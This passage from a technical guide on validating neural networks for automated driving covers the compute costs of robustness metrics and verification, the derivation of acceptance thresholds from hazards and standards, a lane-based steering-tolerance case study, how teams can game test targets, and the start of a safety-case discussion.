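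Rounding errors are usually tiny in a network that nobody has manipulated, and they can matter only when the proved bound is very close to the limit, as may have happened in the cruise control benchmark. In the worked example, the proved bound of 2 is 0.5 below the limit, a margin far larger than the rounding errors. The finding is more serious when a team buys a trained network from a supplier or downloads one, because a margin does not protect against deliberate manipulation. The team then has to control where the network comes from as well as verify it.

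Szász and colleagues suggest that verifiers should model the deployed computation. If the car's computer always performs the same operations in the same order, interval bounds that follow this order, with the same precision and rounding, are valid for the deployed network. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover every possible order, which they expect to require a great deal of computation. They provide no tool for either case.

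Another solution is fixed-point arithmetic, which represents values as scaled whole numbers. Szász and colleagues point out that its rounding errors have a known limit, so a verifier can include them in the proof. Many networks in cars already run on whole numbers to save time and energy. Converting a network to this form changes its weights, however, so the team has to verify the converted version rather than the original.

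## What each metric costs to compute

A team that retrains its network, or converts it for the car's computer, has to repeat every measurement that involves the network. The cost of one run therefore determines how often the team can measure at all. In the table, k is the size of the groups in a coverage metric and p is a failure rate:

| Metric | What the team has to supply | Forward passes per image | What drives the cost | What the result is worth |
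|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-projection coverage | category labels, list of impossible combinations | 0 | number of categories to the power k, and the experts' rules | diagnostic of the data |
| Performance by scenario class | category labels, correct answers | 1 | images | estimate, weak for small classes |
| Neuron k-activation | access to one layer | 1 | neurons in the layer, to the power k | diagnostic |
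| Activation pattern | access to one layer, images of one scenario class | 1 | images | diagnostic |
| Perturbation loss, fixed list | correct answers, image filters or a simulator | 1, plus 1 per disturbance | disturbances and strengths | upper bound on robustness |
| Gradient attack | correct answers, weights, gradients | about 60 for 20 steps | steps and restarts | upper bound, usually tighter |
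| Occlusion metrics | outlines of the objects | 1 per patch position | image area and step width | diagnostic |
| Random sampling | correct answers, operating profile | 1 per sample | 1/p | statistical bound |
| Multilevel splitting | correct answers, perturbation distribution | up to 10 million per round | logarithm of 1/p | statistical estimate |
| Randomized smoothing | correct answers, noise level | about 100,000 | number of votes | proof with a small chance of error, for the smoothed classifier |
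| Bound propagation | weights, input set | no fixed number | size of the network | proof or "unknown" |
| Exact verification | weights, input set | no fixed number | exponential in the worst case | proof, counterexample or timeout |

### A budget for 10,000 images

Suppose a team has 10,000 test images, one graphics card that processes one image at a time, and a network that takes 10 milliseconds per forward pass.

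Ten milliseconds is optimistic for some current detectors. In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026), a YOLO network took 36 to 46 milliseconds per frame to detect pedestrians on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, and Faster R-CNN took about twice as long. *AdROD* (2026), which presents a defence for driving detectors, apparently gives running times as multiples of the undefended detector's. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small Nvidia computer for robots and vehicles, a version that takes 13.11 times as long processes 5.4 images per second, and one that takes 5.08 times as long processes 13.9. Both work out to about 14 milliseconds per image for the undefended detector. The detectors in the first paper were slower even though they ran on much more powerful hardware, so the choice of network, the image resolution and the software can matter more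 than the graphics card.

The budget below therefore has a second column that assumes a forward pass takes 40 milliseconds. Each step of a gradient attack needs a forward pass and a gradient computation, which takes roughly twice as long, so the budget counts each step as three forward passes.

| Computation | Passes | At 10 ms | At 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair coverage, 40 yes-or-no categories | 0 | none | none |
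| Activation metrics | 10,000 | 100 s | 7 min |
| Seven fixed perturbations, in addition | 70,000 | 700 s | 47 min |
| Gradient attack, 20 steps | 600,000 | 1.7 h | 6.7 h |
| Occlusion maps, 1,200 positions per image | 12 million | 33 h | 5.6 days |
| Smoothing, 100,000 votes per image | 1 billion | 116 days | 463 days |
| Exact verification, limit of 300 s per image | not counted in passes | up to 35 days | up to 35 days |

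Pair coverage has 3,120 cells in this example, and each image marks 780 of them. For 10,000 images, that makes 7.8 million marks, which an ordinary laptop can set in seconds.

For neuron k-activation, counting can take longer than running the network. In a layer of 256 neurons, the program marks 32,640 cells per image for pairs and 2.8 million for triples. At 100 million marks per second, this takes about 3 seconds for pairs and 276 seconds for triples, and the time for triples is almost three times that of the forward passes. A layer of 4,096 neurons has 34 million pair cells and 92 billion triple cells, so only pairs are practical on wide layers.

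The budget leaves out failure probabilities because the time needed to estimate them depends on how low a rate is claimed. At 10 milliseconds per sample, the 2,995 samples for a rate below 1 in 1,000 take 30 seconds, and the 3 million samples for a rate below 1 in a million take 8.3 hours. Multilevel splitting can need 60 million passes, or a week of computation, to estimate a probability of 1 in a million for a single image.

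### Measured times for verification

The 35-day estimate for exact verification assumes that every image uses up its time limit, which is too pessimistic for small networks. But in the certified-accuracy results from Ladner and colleagues, which also cover 10,000 images per network, α,β-CROWN still spent between 1.5 and 16.6 days of computation per network on images it failed to settle within 1,000 seconds.

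A shorter time limit can be enough. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of how to find the parts of a network that explain its behaviour, gave the same verifier 45 seconds per query. The verifier timed out on 1.6% of queries about German traffic signs and 1% of queries about small colour photographs. At that limit, 10,000 queries take at most 5.2 days. But in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved nothing about the binary traffic-sign networks, even with more than ten times as long per property, so a team has to time the verifier on a few dozen of its own images before planning a full run.

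α,β-CROWN typically took about two seconds to find a proof and a third of a second to find a counterexample on the five-input aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Starting the program took another 5.6 seconds. Restarting it for each of 10,000 images would add almost 16 hours, which a team can avoid by loading the network once and running many queries on it.

Bound propagation is becoming practical on much larger networks. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) present Scepter in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*. Scepter precomputes the parts of the calculation that depend only on the network's architecture. They tested it with DeepPoly, a method that, like CROWN, tracks how neurons depend on one another. On graphics cards, Scepter was 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, the library α,β-CROWN builds on. It also finished analyzing VGG-16, which has 13.6 million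 neurons by their count, while the largest network that any competing DeepPoly program completed had 968,000.

The analysis can finish without proving the property, because the bounds may be too loose. The speed helps most when a verifier divides the input set into many parts and analyses each one. With a limit of 25 seconds per property, Scepter proved 68 properties on which the same procedure with auto_LiRPA timed out.

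### Ways to reduce the computation

Batching, or processing several images at once, can shorten the computation without changing the number of passes or the meaning of the result. If it raises the throughput eightfold, the occlusion maps take 4 hours instead of 33, and smoothing takes 14 days instead of 116. The steps of a gradient attack have to run one after another, but the card can run the attack on many images in parallel. The gain depends on memory, which may hold only a few full-size camera images at a time if the detector is large.

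The team can also skip part of the computation for some metrics. Occlusion sensitivity depends only on the patch positions that touch the object, and the pedestrian example by Cheng and colleagues has 30 of these. Computing 30 positions per image instead of 1,200 reduces the time from 33 hours to 50 minutes. Interpretation precision still requires the whole map because it also counts sensitive positions in the background.

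Smoothing needs fewer votes if the team accepts smaller radii. Using 1,000 votes per image instead of 100,000 cuts the computation for 10,000 images from 116 days to 28 hours. The largest radius that the method can certify, which requires all votes to agree, falls from about 3.8σ to about 2.5σ. With fewer votes, the method may also be unable to certify any radius for images with a close vote.

Testing fewer images weakens the claim about the rest, though each proof remains valid for its own image. If a verifier certifies 60 of 100 randomly chosen images, the 95% confidence interval for the whole set runs from about 50% to 70%. With 10,000 images, the interval would extend only about one percentage point either side of the estimate. Even if all 100 pass, we can conclude from the zero-failure rule only that fewer than 3% of such images would fail.

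A sample of images can only underestimate the largest drop in a score, because it may leave out the worst image. The network then looks more robust than it is. Random samples can also miss rare conditions. If 1% of the images show a pedestrian on a rainy night, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. The team can instead draw a fixed number of images from each important condition and weight the results by how common each condition is.

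Using a smaller network saves time at every step and can make verification routine where it was impossible. The results apply only to the smaller network, so this is a good option only if the team is willing to use that network in the car, rather than just as a stand-in for testing.

### Labels, images and retraining

Pair coverage needs no graphics card, but someone has to answer 40 questions about every image. If each answer takes three seconds, labelling 10,000 images takes 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks for one person. More detailed labels take far longer. Human annotators took 10 to 15 minutes per scene to label Nuro's 68 types of traffic conflict, so 10,000 scenes would take 1,700 to 2,500 hours. The occlusion metrics require the exact outline of each object, which adds 167 hours if each image has one object and each outline takes a minute.

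Labelling is also the main obstacle to claims about very low failure rates. The graphics card could run the network on 3 million images in a night, but checking its answers at one minute per image would take 50,000 hours, or about 29 years of work for one person. A simulator avoids this labour, but it only helps if its images are realistic enough to support the claim.

Producing the altered images can take longer than testing them. In *Fast Object Removal Attacks*, the stage that rebuilt each frame without the pedestrian took 38 to 52 milliseconds, about as long as detection. At that speed, making seven altered copies of 10,000 images would take 44 to 60 minutes, while running the network on them would take 12 minutes at the budgeted 10 milliseconds per image. If a physically based fog simulation takes a second per image, making the seven copies would take 19 hours. For new scenes, human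 labour matters more than computing time. Cheng and colleagues wrote in 2018 that producing images or videos to match a scenario was largely semi-automatic and required "huge human efforts".

When the team retrains the network, it can keep the labels and the images with fixed disturbances. It can also keep Scepter's prepared program, which works with any weights as long as the architecture and input size stay the same. It has to repeat all the forward passes and proofs. It also has to recompute the gradient attacks, because the old attack images target the old weights. For ten versions of the network, the first three computations on the graphics card in the 10-millisecond budget take 19 hours in total. Occlusion maps take two weeks, exact verification up to a year, and smoothing more than three years.

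### Which metrics are efficiently computable

The team can recompute seven of Cheng and colleagues' eight metrics overnight for each new version of the network, even at 40 milliseconds per pass. By that practical standard, the 2018 claim of efficient computation holds for those seven. Scenario coverage needs no passes. The two activation metrics, performance by scenario class and weighted confusion can share one pass per image. Fixed perturbations take under an hour, and occlusion sensitivity takes a few hours if the team tests only positions that touch the object.

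Interpretation precision takes too long to compute on the full set and is practical only on a sample. Perturbation loss also becomes slow to compute if the list of perturbations includes a strong attack suite with many restarts, although a single 20-step attack still finishes overnight.

Smoothing and multilevel splitting are far too slow to run on 10,000 images. Exact verification is fast enough only for small networks with a few inputs. Bound propagation may soon be fast enough for full-size camera networks, though loose bounds would still limit what it can prove.

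The activation metrics are among those that need the least compute, but the evidence that they indicate anything about robustness is weak, so needing little compute is a poor reason to rely on a metric. Fixed perturbations are the most useful for the compute they need, because a few minutes is enough to find which disturbances make the network fail.

### An order of work

The cheap metrics can show where the expensive ones are worth running:

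1. Before training, compute pair coverage and collect images for the missing combinations that matter most.
2. Run the network once on all 10,000 images and store its answers and activations. The team can calculate the performance by scenario class, the weighted confusion and the activation metrics from this one run.
3. Run the seven fixed disturbances, then the gradient attack.
4. Choose the conditions with the worst results and the gravest consequences, such as pedestrians at night, and compute full occlusion maps for 500 of those images.
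5. If the network is small enough to verify, choose 100 images from these conditions on which the attack failed. Try bound propagation first, and use exact verification with a limit of 300 seconds for those it leaves undecided.
6. Estimate the failure rate on at least 2,995 fresh samples from the operating profile.

Excluding bound propagation, steps 2 to 6 take at most about 12 hours at 10 milliseconds per pass, or 23 hours at 40 milliseconds. For a large camera network, the team can skip step 5 and use the time to test more disturbances or verify the planning network.

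Maleki and colleagues give a formula for the cost of running several verifiers in sequence:

total time = n₁ × T₁ + n₂ × T₂ + …

Here, n₁ is the number of images that reach the first verifier, T₁ is its average time per image, and so on. A screening step saves time if its time per image is less than the next step's time per image multiplied by the share of images the screening step settles. For example, a 0.6-second gradient attack before a 300-second verification saves time if it finds a counterexample for more than 0.2% of the images, assuming the verifier would have run to its time limit on them.

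The time saved may be modest. In a hypothetical example by Maleki and colleagues, each of three stages takes twice as long as the one before, and the first two each settle 40% of the images. This takes only 25% less time than using the slowest stage for every image. Their experiment with two verifiers cut the time from 156 minutes to 72, a much larger reduction than the formula suggests. The fast verifier settled 14% of the images, so the slow one would still have needed 134 minutes for the rest at its average time per image. Either those 14% had taken more than half of the slow verifier's time, or other improvements contributed. A team should therefore time both verifiers on a sample of its own images.

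Screening with fast tests can miss failures, because an image that passes a fast test may still fail a harder one. Screening with fast verifiers doesn't carry this risk, since a proof from a fast verifier is as good as one from a slow verifier, provided that both are sound. When screening with tests, the team should therefore spend part of the compute budget for the harder tests, perhaps a fifth, on randomly chosen images from conditions that looked good in the earlier steps.

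Step 6 needs new samples because the team chose the images in steps 4 and 5 for the network's poor results on them, and may have used the rest of the original 10,000 to improve the network.

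## Setting acceptance thresholds

A measured value means little until a team compares it with a justified limit. To find that limit, the team starts from a hazard to people on the road and works out how often the network can be allowed to fail. Then, before measuring, it chooses a metric, sets the threshold and confidence level, and freezes the test set.

### From a hazard to a failure probability

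*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed its first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The values below illustrate the method and are not BMW's real targets.

The starting point is a limit for the whole vehicle, which must injure people less often than human drivers do, with a safety factor on top. In the example, human drivers cause ten deaths in a billion hours, or 10^-8 per hour. Each hazardous scenario gets a share of this budget. In one scenario, the car ahead swerves around a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes, and the automated car has to brake. The risk is:

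deaths per hour = scenarios per hour × P(system fails) × P(collision) × P(death)

The scenario occurs once every 50 hours, a failure always leads to a collision, and a tenth of the collisions are fatal. If the limit for the scenario is 10^-9 deaths per hour, the probability of failure per encounter can be at most 10^-9 / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10^-7, or one failure in two million encounters.

A team cannot demonstrate this for a single camera network, because the zero-failure rule would require about six million independent encounters without an error. Werling and colleagues therefore use three channels, based on camera, radar and lidar, and the car brakes if at least two request it. If each channel fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, the vote fails with a probability of about 3p². Each channel may then fail once in about 2,450 encounters, which a team can demonstrate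 with about 7,300 error-free encounters.

This relief depends on the channels failing independently. If 1% of the camera's failures had a cause that also made the lidar fail, both would fail together with a probability of about 4 × 10^-6, eight times the limit. Werling and colleagues mention that radar and lidar can both have trouble separating a stationary object from the background, which could apply to the stopped vehicle in this scenario. Testing all channels on the same encounters can expose a strong common cause. But 7,300 encounters without a double failure only support a double-failure rate below 1 in 2,400, so engineering arguments have to support the rest of the independence claim.

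A factor-of-ten error in the estimated failure probabilities can change whether the vote meets its limit. In the example, the three channels miss the vehicle 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 runs on a test track. Werling and colleagues estimate each probability as (failures + 1)/(runs + 2), which gives roughly 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. The vote then fails with a probability of 1.1 × 10^-5, 22 times the limit. In one passage, however, they print the three estimates as 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000. With those values, the vote would fail with a probability of 1.1 × 10^-7, which is below the limit.

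A criterion also has to state whether it uses this estimate or the upper limit at 95% confidence, because after n runs without a failure the estimate is about 1/n and the limit is about 3/n. The estimate is an average over the possible failure rates, which suits a calculation of expected risk.

The metric should follow from what the car needs. Braking from 60 km/h at 7 m/s², the car stops in 20 metres. With an assumed reaction delay of half a second and a margin of 2 metres, the network has to detect a stopped vehicle 30 metres away. "Detected at 30 metres or more" is a simple pass condition, but it counts a late detection as a complete miss. If the network detects the vehicle at 25 metres, the car hits it at about 24 km/h instead of 60. Werling and colleagues therefore keep the detection distance as a continuous quantity in their risk calculation.

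The measurement conditions also need to be chosen carefully, because a robustness test that applies fog, darkness and dirt separately can miss a dangerous combination. Werling and colleagues illustrate a similar problem with simulated data, looking for factors that change the detection distance. When they vary one factor at a time, they find no significant effect of the stopped vehicle's angle in 100 runs. The angle matters only at high speed, so they detect its effect when they test all 16 combinations of four factors, using 96 runs.

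Finally, they draw 100,000 random cases from a model of the traffic, the sensors and the brakes. This gives 1.12 × 10^-6 severe or fatal injuries per hour for this one scenario, more than seven times the rate for human drivers in all scenarios combined. Their remedy is to limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. A team that misses its target can change the vehicle's behaviour instead of the network and derive the threshold again.

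### What the standards demand

The main standards leave the thresholds for a neural network to the developer:

| Standard | What it provides | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | safety integrity levels for hazards caused by malfunctions | fixed limits for random hardware failures, none for a network's errors |
| ISO 21448 | a process for hazards that arise without any malfunction | the developer, often from accident or driving data |
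| ISO/PAS 8800 | guidance on AI requirements, metrics and thresholds | the developer, from a target for the vehicle |
| UL 4600 | topics that a safety case must address, including metrics | the developer |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | methods for assessing a network's robustness | the developer |

The hazard analysis of ISO 26262 gives each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. The level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test, but it is a poor substitute for a failure rate. For example, the stopped-vehicle hazard gets ASIL B, the second-lowest level, although the system is allowed to fail dangerously only 0.02 × 5 × 10^-7 = 10^-8 times per hour. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, links its levels to failure rates, and this rate lies on the border between its two strictest levels.

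Pavlitska and colleagues point out that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions neural networks. Werling and colleagues add that under ISO 26262, developers are expected to resolve every error they find. This works for programming mistakes, but a perception network will always miss some objects, so developers need to determine how many misses the vehicle can tolerate.

ISO 21448 comes closer to that question, with a clause on specifying acceptance criteria for the residual risk (ISO, 2022). *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) distinguishes the acceptance criterion, which determines whether the remaining risk is acceptable, from the validation target, which is the amount of testing, in hours or miles, that shows whether the system meets the criterion. For a lane-keeping assistant with an attentive driver, the criterion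 might be less than one failure in 1,000 hours. At 95% confidence, the target would then be about 3,000 hours without a failure.

For level 3 and above, the standard suggests breaking the vehicle's risk limit down into requirements for components, but Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to do this. In *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze (2023) examined how the standard requires or suggests quantitative validation and proposed improvements.

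ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the most specific of these documents for AI. Its 172 pages include about one page on "metrics, measurements and threshold design" and an annex on typical performance metrics for machine learning. According to its introduction, detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible because AI applications differ so much and the technology changes quickly. The document is therefore unlikely to give developers specific acceptance thresholds. By June 2026, ISO had listed it for revision.

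Werling and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already broken down the vehicle's risk limit into error rates for the AI component. They argue that developers of level 3 systems have no such breakdown, because ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 do not explain how to produce it. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 supports the factual part of this criticism, since it places hazard and risk analysis outside the document's scope and refers readers to those two standards, among others. Leaving this work to other standards is reasonable only if they describe it well enough. Werling and colleagues also note that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends the same development methods at every integrity level, so the level does not indicate how strict a network's threshold should be.

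Their own framework addresses much of this gap with established methods from risk analysis, and they write that it supported the regulatory approval of BMW's system. This shows that the approach works for slow traffic on motorways, where the list of scenarios is short. A robotaxi in a city would face far more scenarios, and the calculated risk would leave out any that were missing from the list. The lead author works for BMW, and the paper contains no real risk figures that an outsider could check.

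UL's *Intent and key principles* states that UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, defines no pass or fail criteria and sets no acceptable risk levels. The standard prescribes the topics, and the developer has to make claims about them and support those claims.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is about methods. Part 1, a technical report (ISO, 2021), gives an overview with a typical workflow and a list of statistical metrics. Part 2, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which may produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Part 3, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, will do the same for statistical methods and had reached the final draft stage by June 2026.

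When a supplier states that a network follows ISO/PAS 8800 or UL 4600, an assessor still has to ask for each threshold and the calculation behind it, because that statement does not specify how often the network fails.

### A steering limit derived from the lane

*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) derives a threshold entirely from physical quantities and then checks whether a network meets it. The network receives a camera image and outputs a steering angle. All driving took place in the CARLA simulator at a constant 20 miles per hour (8.94 m/s).

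The limit comes from the space beside the car. The lane is 3.500 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, including its mirrors, so a centred car can move (3.500 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres to either side before it leaves the lane. A simple vehicle model, the bicycle model, turns this distance into a steering error:

1. A constant steering error e, in radians, turns a car with speed v and wheelbase L off course at a rate of v × e / L.
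2. After t seconds, its heading is wrong by v × e × t / L.
3. Its sideways speed is v times this heading error, so after T seconds it has moved sideways by v² × T² × e / (2L).
4. Setting this distance equal to 0.668 metres gives e = 2L × 0.668 / (v² × T²).

The wheelbase is 3.005 metres. Ghalan and colleagues use 1.85 seconds for T, the time a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. This gives a steering tolerance of 4.015 / (79.94 × 3.42) = 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees. The network outputs steering as a fraction of the 70-degree maximum, so the tolerance on its output is 0.84/70 = 0.0120.

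They trained two networks for each of two simulated roads, a highway loop and an urban arterial road with tighter corners. One network in each pair was trained only on clear conditions, and the other on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The networks are small: the two for the highway have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU neurons, and the two for the arterial road have 50,944 and 101,888.

The simulator rendered the view from each position twice, once in clear conditions and once with the disturbance. The verified images are mixtures of the two, with a single strength ranging from 0 (clear) to 1 (fully disturbed). At each position, Ghalan and colleagues divided this range into 16 parts and used CROWN, a form of bound propagation, to bound how far the steering could move from its value on the clear image. They then averaged these bounds over the route. A network passes if the average change cannot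 exceed 0.0120 in either direction, even if the strength differs from one position to the next. Each case took a few minutes to verify on one graphics card, about as long as driving it in the simulator.

The table shows the largest distance from the lane centre in the simulated drives, in metres, and the result of the verification. The clear column has no verdict because a clear image cannot differ from itself:

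| Road and training | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 0.28 | 0.40, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Highway, all conditions | 0.12 | 0.11, certified | 0.26, certified | 0.16, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | 0.42 | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, all conditions | 0.40 | 0.59, not certified | 0.30, not certified | 0.67, certified |

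The car stayed in its lane in all five certified cases and left it in five of the seven others. The two exceptions were the arterial network in fog and at night. No single strength broke the limit in these cases, but Ghalan and colleagues found patterns of changing strength that pushed the average to 1.18 and 1.21 times the tolerance. The verified positions are about 14 metres apart, so the fog would have to thicken and thin every few car lengths in a specific pattern to push the average over the tolerance.

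The calculation also covers fog and low-sun strengths at which nobody drove. For the arterial network trained on clear images, a verifier that checked only full-strength images would have certified both conditions, because the average steering error was 0.69 times the tolerance in fog and 0.37 times in low sun. However, the error peaked at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance in fog (s = 0.41) and 1.87 times in low sun (s = 0.60).

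### Where the steering criterion is weak

Ghalan and colleagues write that these intermediate peaks explain why the car left its lane in fog and low sun on the arterial road. But the car drove with both conditions at full strength, where the criterion puts the steering error well inside the tolerance and so misses both failures. The verdict "not certified" matches the outcome of the drives, but it is based on conditions that the car never encountered.

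Averaging over the route is a likely reason. The tolerance describes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, during which the car travels 16.5 metres, but the criterion averages the error over all 133 positions on the arterial road. If the error were five times the tolerance at 13 successive positions and zero elsewhere, the average would be 0.49 times the tolerance, and the network would pass although the car would probably leave the lane. Ghalan and colleagues first used the error on the single worst image, but this rejected networks that drove well. An average over a moving window of about two seconds would fit the derivation better, but it would need images from positions much closer together.

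The criterion also assigns the entire 0.668-metre allowance to the disturbance. The arterial network trained on all conditions already strays 0.40 metres in clear conditions, which leaves about 0.27 metres for the disturbance and would lower the tolerance from 0.0120 to 0.0049. This lower tolerance is pessimistic, because the clear-condition error and the error from the disturbance need not peak at the same place, but ignoring the clear-condition error is too lenient. For this network, the verifier certified low sun, where the car used up the whole allowance, but not night, where it strayed least.

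The reaction time T is the only constant not measured from the car or the road. Ghalan and colleagues fitted it to the steering error at which cars began to leave the lane on the highway, so the perfect agreement there is partly a result of the fit. They report that the highway verdicts stay the same over a 1.7-fold range of T, which includes the 1.5 seconds typical of surprised human drivers. The value matters more on the arterial road, where the peak in fog was 1.01. Because the tolerance varies with 1/T², reducing T by a hundredth of a second would bring that peak below the limit. At 1.5 seconds, the peak would be 0.66, although the car left the lane on every lap.

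Higher speed also reduces the tolerance. At 60 miles per hour with the same T, it would be one ninth as large, or less than a tenth of a degree of steering. The highway results therefore apply to a car travelling at city speeds.

Mixing two images also changes contrast differently from thinning the fog. If fog with a visibility of 150 metres becomes half as dense, the remaining contrast rises from 67% to 82% for an object 20 metres away and from 14% to 37% for one 100 metres away. A mixture would need an s of 0.55 to match the near object and 0.73 to match the distant one, so no single mixture looks like the thinner fog. Ghalan and colleagues had tried a physical fog formula, but the networks reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog. The mixtures may have a similar problem, since nobody has compared them with rendered fog of intermediate density. The study used no real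 fog, and the method could not handle rain because the simulator draws it with random motion.

The arterial result also depends on a favourable network. Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more networks with different random seeds and two widths, and none passed a somewhat stricter driving test. The derivation from lane width to steering angle is still a good example for other teams, because every step has a unit and a reviewer can dispute each number separately. The agreement between the criterion and the drives needs testing on roads and strengths that were not used to choose the criterion.

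### Thresholds without a physical scale

Thresholds for coverage ratios and score drops cannot be derived from a physical quantity such as lane width. For pair coverage, the natural threshold is all feasible pairs, since only missing data prevents a team from reaching it. In the motorway example, which has 56 feasible pairs, a threshold of 95% would allow two pairs to be missing, and these could be "rain at night" and "wet road at night". If the team cannot cover a pair, it should name the pair, give the reason and state what protects the vehicle in the meantime, such as handing control to the driver in that condition.

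A team can set the minimum number of images per cell from the failure rate it wants to claim for that cell. For a rate below 1% at 95% confidence, the zero-failure rule requires 299 independent encounters. The motorway example has nine cells, one for each combination of weather and road curvature, so it requires 2,691 encounters. But even a network with a true failure rate of 0.1% has only a 7% chance of getting them all right. Allowing two failures in 628 encounters per cell supports the same claim and raises that chance of acceptance to about 79%, but requires 5,652 encounters in total.

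Acceptance thresholds should apply to each condition separately. Mahin and colleagues found that YOLO11m detected 55% of people on clear days and 36% at night. On a test set with one night scene in ten, it would average 53% and pass a 50% threshold despite falling below it at night.

It is hard to set a limit on the drop in a network's score, because nobody can say why a drop of 0.1 should be safe and 0.2 dangerous. It is usually better to set the limit on a measurement tied directly to safe driving. For fog, the team can measure the distance at which the network first detects a pedestrian and require that it exceed the stopping distance at every fog density in the operational design domain (ODD). Where no such measurement exists, the team can compare the network with its last accepted version, which will at least reveal a decline.

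The threshold also needs a margin for variation between training runs. In the Mars frost experiment by Le and Cao, the certified share averaged 77.3% across ten random seeds, with a standard deviation of 6.0 percentage points. If the threshold were 70%, about one in nine retrained networks would fail, assuming a normal distribution.

An invented criterion for one hazard shows how much has to be in writing before the first measurement. It assumes that other sensors catch most of the network's misses:

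| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | the car hits a pedestrian at night |
| Metric | share of encounters in which the network first detects the pedestrian closer than 30 metres |
| Threshold | below 1% in each of the nine combinations of weather and curvature |
| Confidence | 95% per combination, with at most two failures in 628 encounters |
| Test set | real night drives from the ODD, one sample per encounter, at most 20 encounters per drive |
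| Network | the final version on the car's computer, with the detection threshold used in the car |
| Side condition | no more than a stated number of false alarms per hour |

### How teams can game a target

When a release depends on a number, people look for the easiest way to reach it, often without intending to deceive. For example, if the criterion above counted images, near-duplicates from 21 seconds of video of one pedestrian would meet the requirement of 628 for a combination. The criterion therefore counts encounters and limits how many may come from one drive.

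A team can also train the network on the disturbances in the test, such as its fog filter. The measured loss then shrinks even if real fog causes as many errors as before, so the acceptance test needs fog from a different source. Werling and colleagues recommend restricting the developers' access to the validation data, because even indirect knowledge of it can influence their decisions. A separate group can keep the images and the list of disturbances and tell the developers only whether the network passed. Detailed results would be more useful to them but would also reveal information about the test.

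Repeated attempts make it more likely that an inadequate network passes by chance, even if the test is secret. A network whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If a team submits ten such networks, each tested on new samples, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each network's chance of passing would have to be about 0.5%. Showing a failure rate below 1% would then take 528 error-free encounters per network instead of 299. The team should decide the number of attempts in advance and report the failed ones.

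Metrics that measure a change can give good scores to poor networks. Under the steering criterion, for example, a network that always steers straight ahead never reacts to fog, so the verifier would certify it for every disturbance, even though the car would leave the road at the first bend. Ghalan and colleagues exclude such networks by first requiring every network to drive the route in clear conditions. Any limit on a drop in performance needs a similar minimum for performance without the disturbance.

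Changing the definitions can still make a network pass without improving it. Excluding a rare combination as impossible raises the coverage, and so does merging two bins. A lower detection threshold finds more pedestrians but causes more false alarms, so the criterion above limits both missed pedestrians and false alarms. Reducing the perturbation size makes a network easier to certify. Each of these changes can have a good technical reason, so forbidding them would be impractical. It is enough to record every change to the criterion with its date and reason, and to recompute the earlier results under the new definition. If the network passes only under the new definition, the reviewer knows to examine that change.

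## Using the results in a safety case

A network that meets its acceptance criteria has passed a set of tests. To use this result in a safety case, the team has to explain why the tests support a claim about the car on the road, state what that explanation assumes, and answer reasons to doubt it.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw such an argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Its main elements are:

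- goals, which are claims such as "the detector finds pedestrians in time";
- strategies, which explain how the team splits a goal into smaller ones, for instance by weather;
- solutions, the notation's name for pieces of evidence such as test reports;
- assumptions, which the argument relies on without proving them;
- context, such as the ODD or the version of the network.

The diagram puts the main goal at the top, with arrows leading down through strategies and smaller goals to the evidence. A reviewer can see at once which goals lack evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) points out that the notation gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough, and that teams sometimes draw the diagram only after making the decisions it should have guided.

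### The nn-dependability-kit argument

In their safety-case diagram, Cheng and colleagues argue for the network's correctness in each phase of the product's life, and they assume that the hardware and software have no faults. The last column of the table combines assumptions that they name with others that the evidence needs:

| Phase | Goal | Evidence from the toolbox | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
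| Data preparation | correct labels, data from all operating scenarios | k-projection coverage, proposals for missing scenarios | the list of categories is complete |
| Training and validation | correct answers in each scenario, decisions that engineers understand | interpretation precision, occlusion sensitivity | the network detects objects in images |
| Testing | tolerance of known disturbances | perturbation loss | the simulated disturbances resemble real ones |
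| Testing | obedience to stated rules | formal verification | engineers can write the rules as formulas |
| Operation | warnings when the training data does not support a decision | activation pattern monitor | the car responds safely to a warning |

The assumption about formulas holds for the network that selects the vehicle to follow, because engineers can write "if boxes 9 and 10 are empty, do not select them" as a few linear constraints. The assumption fails for a camera detector, because nobody can write a formula that describes every image of a pedestrian.

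Cheng and colleagues call the diagram simplified and possibly incomplete, and they describe no thresholds for its metrics. The top goal is that the network functions correctly, which can only mean that it fails less often than a stated rate, so this goal needs a number too.

### A fragment for a front-camera detector

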